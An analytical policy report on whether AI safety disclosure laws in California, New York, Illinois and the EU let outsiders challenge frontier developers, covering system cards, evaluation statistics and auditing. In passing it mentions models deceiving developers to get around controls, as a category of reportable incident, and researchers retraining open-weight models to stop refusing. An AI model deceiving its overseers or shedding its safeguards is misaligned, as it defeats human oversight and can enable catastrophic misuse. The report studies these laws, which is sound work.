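# Whether mandated disclosure of AI safety evaluations enables outside challenge to developers

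## What AI developers must disclose, and to whom

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they test their models for severe dangers and what the tests found. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. The EU's AI Act imposes comparable duties, and developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they meet them.

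One argument for these laws is that outsiders can use the disclosures to contest a developer's claim that its model is safe. The outsider might be a watchdog group, a litigant, a regulator, a researcher or an investor. The argument needs four conditions to hold together:

1. The disclosed information is true, and specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong.
2. It reaches someone able to use it.
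3. That person has somewhere to take it, such as a court, an agency or a legislature.
4. The result can change what the developer does.

The statutes do much to determine whether outsiders can challenge a developer effectively, because they set what the developer must write down, who receives it and who may go to court over it. A litigant can't use a detailed report that stays in a confidential agency file, and a public report made up of generalities contains nothing specific to dispute. Even proving a disclosure false has little effect if the fine is trivial and the model stays on sale.

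A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, and how well its safeguards work. For example, an evaluator might give a model access to a practice network with known security holes and count how often it breaks in without help. A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for which dangers it tests for, which results count as thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 is an early example. The American statutes call such a plan a "frontier AI framework".

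An outside challenge is an attempt by someone outside an AI company to contest its safety claims or conduct before a court, a regulator, a legislature, investors or the public. For example, a watchdog group might ask California's attorney general to investigate a developer for departing from its own safety framework.

### Which companies and which dangers

California's *SB 53* (2025) imposes duties on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that could help outsiders challenge a developer apply only to large frontier developers.

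The Act deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

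SB 53 does not help someone who complains that a chatbot encouraged one teenager to harm himself, or that a model treats job applicants unfairly. Developers often evaluate their models for such problems and publish the results, but the law does not require them to.

### What the public gets in California

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, how it weighs both before a release, how it uses third parties to assess risk, and how it protects model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy). The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

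Nothing in the list sets a limit on how dangerous a model can be. The developer chooses the thresholds, the tests and the consequences, and failing to comply with its own framework is then a violation. That gives its lawyers a reason to write vague commitments. A promise of "appropriate mitigations" gives challengers very little to check, unlike a commitment to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a named test.

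An earlier version of California's SB 53, included in the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required developers to describe "in specific detail" the testing procedures they use to assess catastrophic risk. The final text requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a legal explainer, also lists disclosure of testing among the requirements dropped as the bill narrowed.

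The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must provide a website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

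The word "summaries" matters to a challenger because the Act sets no minimum length for them and does not require developers to disclose the test questions, the number of attempts, the scores or the conditions under which the evaluators worked. A developer could lawfully write only "No third party took part" about outside evaluators. The developer also has some say over when it must publish a new report, because it explains in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require one. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model that a company uses only internally needs no public report.

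The ban on false statements gives these documents legal weight. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large one may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception late in the bill's passage. Because of it, a challenger must show more than that a statement was wrong. If a developer reports that a model cannot help an amateur build a weapon, and an outside laboratory later shows that it can, the developer may answer that it believed its own tests and had reasonable grounds to. The developer holds most of the evidence on both points.

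Developers may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention rule could be very useful to an investigator who can compel documents. But a company that has to publish only a summary can omit most information without redacting anything.

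### What goes only to the state

Two further kinds of information go to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency.

A large frontier developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. These summaries may be the most interesting material in the scheme, since companies tend to use their strongest models internally before selling them. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement.

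Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, as well as loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the deception category doesn't require actual harm. If a criminal group copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would have no incident to report under SB 53.

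Members of the public may also file incident reports with the office, which is the only way the Act lets an outsider start a process without the attorney general. The office must review developers' reports but "may review" those from the public.

The Act exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, on the ground that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027 the office will produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents for the legislature and the governor. The office and the attorney general may also pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. This power could let legislators learn about a particular incident, but it gives litigants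 and journalists no right to the information.

### Who can enforce SB 53

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, through a civil action, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. The California State Assembly's analysis puts the earlier cap at $10 million. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that published a false statement about catastrophic risk would break the Act without facing a fine under it. One maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. If the law changes developers' behaviour, publicity, the cost of an investigation, or the use of a violation in another case would probably matter more than the size of the fine.

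SB 53 does not give private persons a right to sue (a private right of action) over its disclosure duties. A lawsuit based on other law is still possible, because the Act's duties add to existing law and do not limit remedies that people already have.

Employees are the exception. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the protected report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee without the report. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person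 who made the report.

These terms are strong but cover a small group. They apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. The section protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the matter, but not reports to newspapers or watchdog groups. California's general whistleblower statute still covers other staff who report violations.

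### New York and Illinois

According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment brought it close to California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before the amendment, the bill would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Future of Privacy Forum described it. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), has no such prohibition, and it allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

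The definitions, the framework, the transparency report, the ban on false statements and the redaction rules match California's nearly word for word. A few differences bear on outside challenge:

- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. California's text lacks the first phrase and has "approaches" for the second. A New York prosecutor could build an argument on that, though no court has tested it.
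- Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore widen public disclosure without a new statute.
- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, running from the point at which they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.
- The office must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the quarterly one, and must consider passing reports to the attorney general.
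- There is no whistleblower section, and the text rules out a private right of action in so many words.

New York, like California, exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public-records law. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contacts. The office will publish a list of filers, so outsiders will at least know which companies the law covers.

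Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the law, developers will send internal-use summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and will report incidents to that agency and to the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only each state's attorney general can enforce these laws.

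Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, required from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first such mandate in the United States. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A summary of the Act by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the agency and the attorney general.

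If that summary is right, Illinois will be the first of these states to give the public an outside auditor's judgment of a developer's conduct. But the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily, and a clean audit does not show that the model is safe. An early draft of SB 53 would have required a similar audit from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general, but legislators removed the requirement.

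### California's two audit laws

In September 2026 California returned to auditing with a less demanding law, SB 813. It creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as a voluntary framework, and the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. Earlier versions would also have created a state commission on AI standards and had the state develop minimum standards. Amendments of 24 August removed both provisions, a change welcomed by BSA, a software industry association.

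The designated organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance. They need not report what they found at any particular company. In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the law identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Plaintiffs may occasionally benefit from this provision, but defendants are more likely to use it, because companies choose whether to have an audit and will mostly choose one when they expect to pass.

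AB 1405, which passed alongside it, regulates the auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must meet independence rules, and any person can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The audit report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the bill gives outsiders no right to read it.

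### The European Union

The EU collects more information from developers than any American state does, but makes less of it public. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. To meet these duties, signatories to the Code of Practice of July 2025 write a framework and, for each model, a report that sets out their evaluations, their mitigations and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They send both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish summarised versions at most, and only if and so far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

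In return, the regulator has powers that the American agencies lack. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees the three state laws together as a coherent regime that moves American regulation toward something comparable to the EU's Act. That seems fair on scope and subject matter, but the two systems differ in who can act on the information. The EU relies on an informed regulator, while the states rely more on publication, backed by an attorney general.

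| Duty | Who receives it | Does the public see it? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, with redactions | State attorney general |
| Transparency report at release (same three states) | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, but evaluations only in summary | State attorney general |
| Ban on false or misleading statements (California, New York) | Not a filing; covers the developer's statements on catastrophic risk and its framework | Not applicable | State attorney general |
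| Summaries of risk from internal use | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency management agency | No in California and New York, where they are exempt from records requests | State attorney general |
| Critical safety incident reports | The same agencies; in Illinois also the attorney general | No in California and New York, apart from anonymised totals in annual reports to lawmakers | State attorney general |
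| Employee reports of danger or violations (California) | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | No, apart from anonymised totals | The employee, who can sue over retaliation |
| Independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Summary and redacted report, according to Carahsoft | Illinois attorney general |
| Voluntary audit (California, SB 813 and AB 1405) | The audited company | No duty to publish | State agency, against the auditor only |
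| EU framework and model report | AI Office | A summary at most | European Commission |
| EU serious-incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | European Commission |

The public cannot see almost all of the specific disclosures in this table. In 2026, for example, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, sued to obtain the federal government's framework for testing AI models. A challenger in that position has to use its first lawsuit to find out what the government and the developers agreed to test. Until it knows that, it cannot argue that a test was too weak or that a developer released a model despite a bad result.

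The federal government could also override the state rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the Trump administration has tried to pre-empt state regulation of AI, and SB 53's own terms say that it yields to any federal law that does so. Meanwhile, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites a Michigan bill as an example.

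### Why California expected disclosure to produce accountability

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 with mandatory audits and a shutdown requirement, and asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), did not endorse any bill but supplied much of the reasoning, and some of the wording, for SB 53, which passed.

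Bommasani and colleagues propose that policymakers require AI companies to publish information according to clear standards, and then have others check it. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and the industry has not settled on norms for sharing what it knows, so there is "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and pre-deployment testing. With checked information, consumers, the public and future policymakers can make better-informed decisions, and companies that expect scrutiny have a reason to behave better. Whistleblower protections and safe harbours, which legally protect outsiders who test a model, bring out information that a company would not volunteer. Reports of incidents after release show where harm is occurring, and regulators can often respond with powers they already have. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach "trust but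 verify" and draw on the history of consumer products and energy policy to support it.

The argument is sensible, but SB 53 enacts only part of what it recommends. The law includes whistleblower protections and incident reports, but it lets each developer write its own framework instead of setting clear standards. It also doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators or give those evaluators a safe harbour. Bommasani and colleagues also concede that AI evaluation does not yet have a rigorous science behind it, so even an honest and complete disclosure may report a test that measures the danger badly. By their own reasoning, we should expect less accountability from SB 53 than from the package they described.

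*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, explains the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and says the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The text of the Act only weakly supports this. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, and the attorney general can sue, but no provision lets an agency inspect a model or rerun an evaluation. The report also says that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Its contributors are well informed but not entirely detached, because one member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

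In both reports, those who hold developers to account are mostly officials, consumers and later legislators. Private challengers with legal claims play a secondary role at best. A law designed this way could achieve its own aims and still do little to enable outside challenge.

### What the mandate adds to voluntary disclosure

Developers published system cards and safety frameworks for years before any law required them. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" reported consistently and sufficiently. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding. The mandate's effect is therefore only the disclosure that would be missing without it, not everything an outsider can now read in a system card.

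A company under commercial pressure can abandon a voluntary practice without breaking any rule, but a large frontier developer can no longer legally stop publishing its framework or release a new model without a report. The report must be out by the day of release, when a critic can still affect how people receive the model. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and give a reason, whereas before it could have quietly edited a web page.

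The larger change under SB 53 is that a developer violates the law if it breaches its framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it. When frameworks were voluntary, anyone who wanted to enforce one had to bring the complaint under general law on deception. Challengers have already invoked SB 53 against OpenAI. The confidential summaries and incident reports are also new, but they help officials and leave outsiders in roughly the same position as before.

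The mandate adds least to what developers disclose about the content of their evaluations, because the leading developers' system cards already went beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires. A developer that published a long, detailed card in 2025 could cut it to a few pages of accurate summary in 2026 and still comply, unless its own framework committed it to more.

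## Whether an outsider can check a published safety evaluation

System cards are the most detailed safety evidence that the leading developers publish, so they give critics the best chance of checking a claim. Checking can still be hard, as OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its o3 model shows. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote to measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its earlier model o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

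A critic would need most of the details in the table below to contest that conclusion. The right-hand column follows *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which checked this card and two others for such details.

| What a critic needs | What OpenAI published for the o3 virology result |
|---|---|
| The questions | No example question |
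| The answer format | Yes: multiple choice, with one option to pick |
| The margin of error | No labelled confidence interval |
| The prompts and tools that the testers used | No full account |
| A human score for comparison | Yes |
| The result that would have changed OpenAI's conclusion | Not stated in concrete terms |

The critic would also need access to the same model, and would need to know whether its safeguards were on during the test.

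The answer format mattered most. SecureBio recommends a version of the test in which the model must identify every correct answer, which is much harder than picking one. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. o3's improvement over o1 probably didn't show in the easier format because both models were already scoring about as high as that format allowed.

OpenAI's figure was accurate, and OpenAI had stated the format. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out. A developer in the same position today could plausibly rely on SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. SecureBio was also an unusual critic because it had written the questions and could run them on both models.

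### What twenty failures can show

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a dangerous task in all 20 attempts. Let r be the model's true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed if the testers could go on forever. If the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − r)^20. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for r:

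(1 − r)^20 = 0.05

1 − r = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

r ≈ 0.139

A model that succeeds on about 14% of attempts would still fail all 20 attempts in about one test out of 20. A 14% success rate is high for a dangerous task, especially if the user can try repeatedly and recognise a success, because ten attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one. To lower the upper limit on the success rate from 14% to 5%, the developer would need 59 straight failures, and to lower it to 1%, 299.

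Stronger prompting could push the true rate above 14%, because the calculation covers only the set-up that the testers used. The success rate depends on the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and any extra training, as well as on the model. If the true rate in the developer's set-up was 5%, the testers would see 20 straight failures about 36% of the time. A user might later find a prompt that tripled the rate to 15%, and the testers could not have ruled that out by making more attempts with the weaker prompt.

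Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They recommend treating evaluation results as lower bounds on what a model can do and adding a safety margin.

A critic can do this arithmetic without access to the model if the developer has published the number of attempts, which SB 53 does not require. The result is a fair objection to a claim that the model "cannot" do the task. But it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because a model with a true success rate of zero would also fail all 20 attempts.

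### Whether the safeguards were on

A low score on a test of dangerous chemistry can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has it but refused to answer. Bowen and colleagues separate these cases by distinguishing a "pre-mitigation" model, which refuses nothing, from the "post-mitigation" model that customers use. Testing the pre-mitigation model estimates what someone could do after stealing the model's weights or getting past its safeguards. Testing the post-mitigation model shows how well the safeguards work, though only against the attacks the testers thought of.

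Bowen and colleagues reviewed what developers had published about their 2024 models and found that they rarely reported both:

- OpenAI did so for o1, with scores for each version.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for weapons-related knowledge without saying how often it refused, and gave no results for the version on sale.
- Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. It wrote that refusals had increased but gave no rates.
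- Meta's public account of its chemical and biological testing for Llama 3.1 was one sentence, which said that it had not detected a meaningful uplift for malicious actors.
- DeepSeek's model card for V3 had no safety evaluation at all.

They also ran their own small experiment on four models. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer but still tested relevant knowledge. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

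OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% of the chemistry questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and the other three with 10–15%, or only about four to six requests each. Whether a model passes depends heavily on the threshold. If 60% on the chemistry questions is too high, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models pass. A critic who knows the score but not the developer's threshold can't say that the developer failed its own test.

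The experiment shows that an outsider with ordinary access can sometimes establish a minimum level of capability. This is useful because a challenger usually wants to show that a model is more dangerous than the developer claimed. But answering chemistry questions is very different from helping someone build a weapon, and developers' most important claims are usually about whether a model can give that kind of help.

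### How much developers publish

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover what a critic needs to know: the threat that a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the best performance out of the model, the scores, the comparison with humans, and how the developer interpreted the results. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a poor test perfectly.

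Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to the o3 card and to the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of them scored each test independently, and all three settled disagreements. The companies could comment before the scores became final. The best-reported test in the o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in the Claude card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19.

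Of the 23 criteria in the tally, 16 were partly met by at least one developer across the three cards. No developer had met the other seven, which included three things a critic needs to dispute a result: an example question, a full description of how the testers prompted the model, and a statement of what result would prove the conclusion wrong.

Some of the gaps looked easy to fill. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they took the harder version of the virology test. Still, Google's own chart showed only that the model was better than earlier Gemini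 models.

Private tests are even harder to assess. Anthropic reported Claude's results on 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without publishing any of them. A reader can't tell whether the questions asked for facts a student could look up or for the kind of planning a real attempt would need. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question, redacted if necessary. Readers would learn a lot from it, and publishing it wouldn't spoil the test.

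They picked these cards because they were among the most detailed available. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which also cover subjects such as training data and energy use. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall probably comes from changes to the index, so the 2025 scores are more informative than the trend. Only nine indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before.

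Most of the companies publish evaluations, but Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible only if the developer releases the code and prompts, and no company did so for its tests of safeguards. IBM met all five indicators about risk, OpenAI and Anthropic met three each, Google met one and xAI met none. IBM's result shows that a company can publish this much, but IBM also releases its model's weights, so it has less to keep secret.

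Safety frameworks matter as much as the cards, because a critic has to compare a result with what the developer promised to do about it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, but most companies could make much firmer commitments by adopting ones that others have already made.

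Scores for commitments to share evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest and OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%. All twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. When a system card quotes a favourable outside evaluator, the reader therefore has no promise that the developer also included the evaluator's unfavourable findings. The scores don't show that any company has suppressed a finding.

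Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so their results don't show whether companies kept them or whether a company with a vague framework is careful in practice. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had scored.

All four studies of developers' documents cover material from before SB 53 took effect, so they are best read as a baseline for what developers disclosed without it.

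### How far the problems with training-data disclosure carry over

California and the EU also require developers to publish summaries of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules rest on three fallacies. The first is a specification gap, because the required disclosure is too thin for lawmakers' purpose. For example, a one-line statement that a dataset contains personal information doesn't tell a person whether her own data is in it. The second is an enforcement gap between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring that it is accurate. The third is an impact gap, because accurate disclosure may still not change what companies do or what the public understands.

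The specification gap carries over almost unchanged, because the summaries that SB 53 requires can leave out most of what a critic needs.

The enforcement gap applies only partly to safety evaluations. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely verify a description of training data by questioning the finished model. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and no set of questions will reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Safety evaluations are in principle much easier to check than data summaries because they describe the model's behaviour. If a developer reports that its model will not help with a certain task, anyone with access can ask it to.

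But a system card also contains claims about what happened inside the company, such as how many attempts the testers made, how long they had, and whether they ran other tests that went badly. Nobody can check those claims by using the model, and even a critic who reproduces every result in the card can't tell which results the developer left out. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with data, where an outsider may be able to confirm that a listed dataset was used but can hardly confirm that the list is complete.

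For training data, they expect that people who know a disclosure is wrong, such as data workers and vendors, may have to push for its verification. For evaluations, the equivalent people are the developer's own testers and contractors, but SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover the contractors.

### Challenging compliance and challenging a result

Without special access, an outsider who reads the public documents carefully can often show that a report is missing, omits something the developer promised, or contradicts the developer's safety framework.

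Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before the model card and technical report, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to publishing them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, published a month after the model, had no such thresholds. A critic could establish all of this by comparing published documents, and a missing report now also violates SB 53.

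Vague frameworks limit this kind of challenge. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so a critic can rarely show that a company broke a commitment. Critics also have to identify which document applies. In December 2025 Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered the more comprehensive of the two. If a company treats the shorter document as its statutory framework, a departure from the longer one may not violate the statute.

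A critic generally has to rerun a test to show that its reported result is wrong. This is possible for a model with public weights, because anyone can download a copy and retrain it so that it stops refusing. Bowen and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3 models and found that the retrained models refused far less and kept their scores on the chemistry questions.

Most of the strongest American models are available only through the developer's own service, which makes it hard for a critic to reproduce the developer's tests. The version on sale may differ from the one the developer tested, and it runs with safeguards that the developer may have turned off for testing. The test questions may also be private. If the critic gets a different result, the developer can attribute it to any of these factors. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate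 every result, because the developer may have used private versions of the model, the software around it or the test itself.

Safety evaluations are also harder for outsiders to check when the subject is dangerous. The clearest proof that a model helps people make a biological weapon would be working instructions, which no responsible critic would publish or want to hold. Developers have the same reason to keep their test materials private, so their secrecy is often justified even when it also suits the company.

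A small watchdog group can compare a model's card with the developer's safety framework in a few days, but disputing a biology result takes specialists, a good test and the budget to run it. We should therefore expect most outside challenges to be about missing or inconsistent documents. Such challenges are worth making, but a company can publish everything it promised and still be wrong about how dangerous its model is.

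### Access and legal protection for researchers

Developers can make outside testing easier by giving researchers free credits or access to versions of a model that the public can't use. They can also make it risky, because terms of service commonly forbid users from getting around a model's safeguards, and someone who tests those safeguards has to try to do that. The developer can close the tester's account, and the tester may also worry about a lawsuit.

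Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop for researchers, companies and officials. It reports broad support among the speakers for legal safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, and technical safe harbours, which would keep developers from suspending the testers' accounts.

In software security, companies already publish rules for reporting flaws, and many pay people who find them. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said at the workshop that existing legal protections cover testing for security flaws, and that lawmakers should extend them explicitly to other AI risks such as discrimination and harmful outputs. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described his own procedure for disclosing a flaw in an AI model as little more than writing a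 paper and posting it online.

Companies can adopt a safe harbour without a statute, and some have. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has seven indicators on monitoring after release, including a published policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, a bug bounty and a process for reporting flaws. In 2025, IBM met all seven, OpenAI met five, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney met none.

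Adding a safe harbour to SB 53 would be a sensible, low-burden improvement because it would remove a legal threat to the people best placed to find errors. It would help most with claims about safeguards, which researchers can test on the public version of a model. It would help much less with claims about underlying capabilities, because researchers would still lack access to a version of the model without safeguards.

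### Whether auditors and regulators can do the checking

Defenders of limited public disclosure reasonably reply that the public doesn't need to check every result if someone competent can do so in private. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) make this case for models that developers use inside their own companies. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they recommend publishing high-level or redacted summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. STREAM similarly lets a developer withhold a dangerous detail if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the card.

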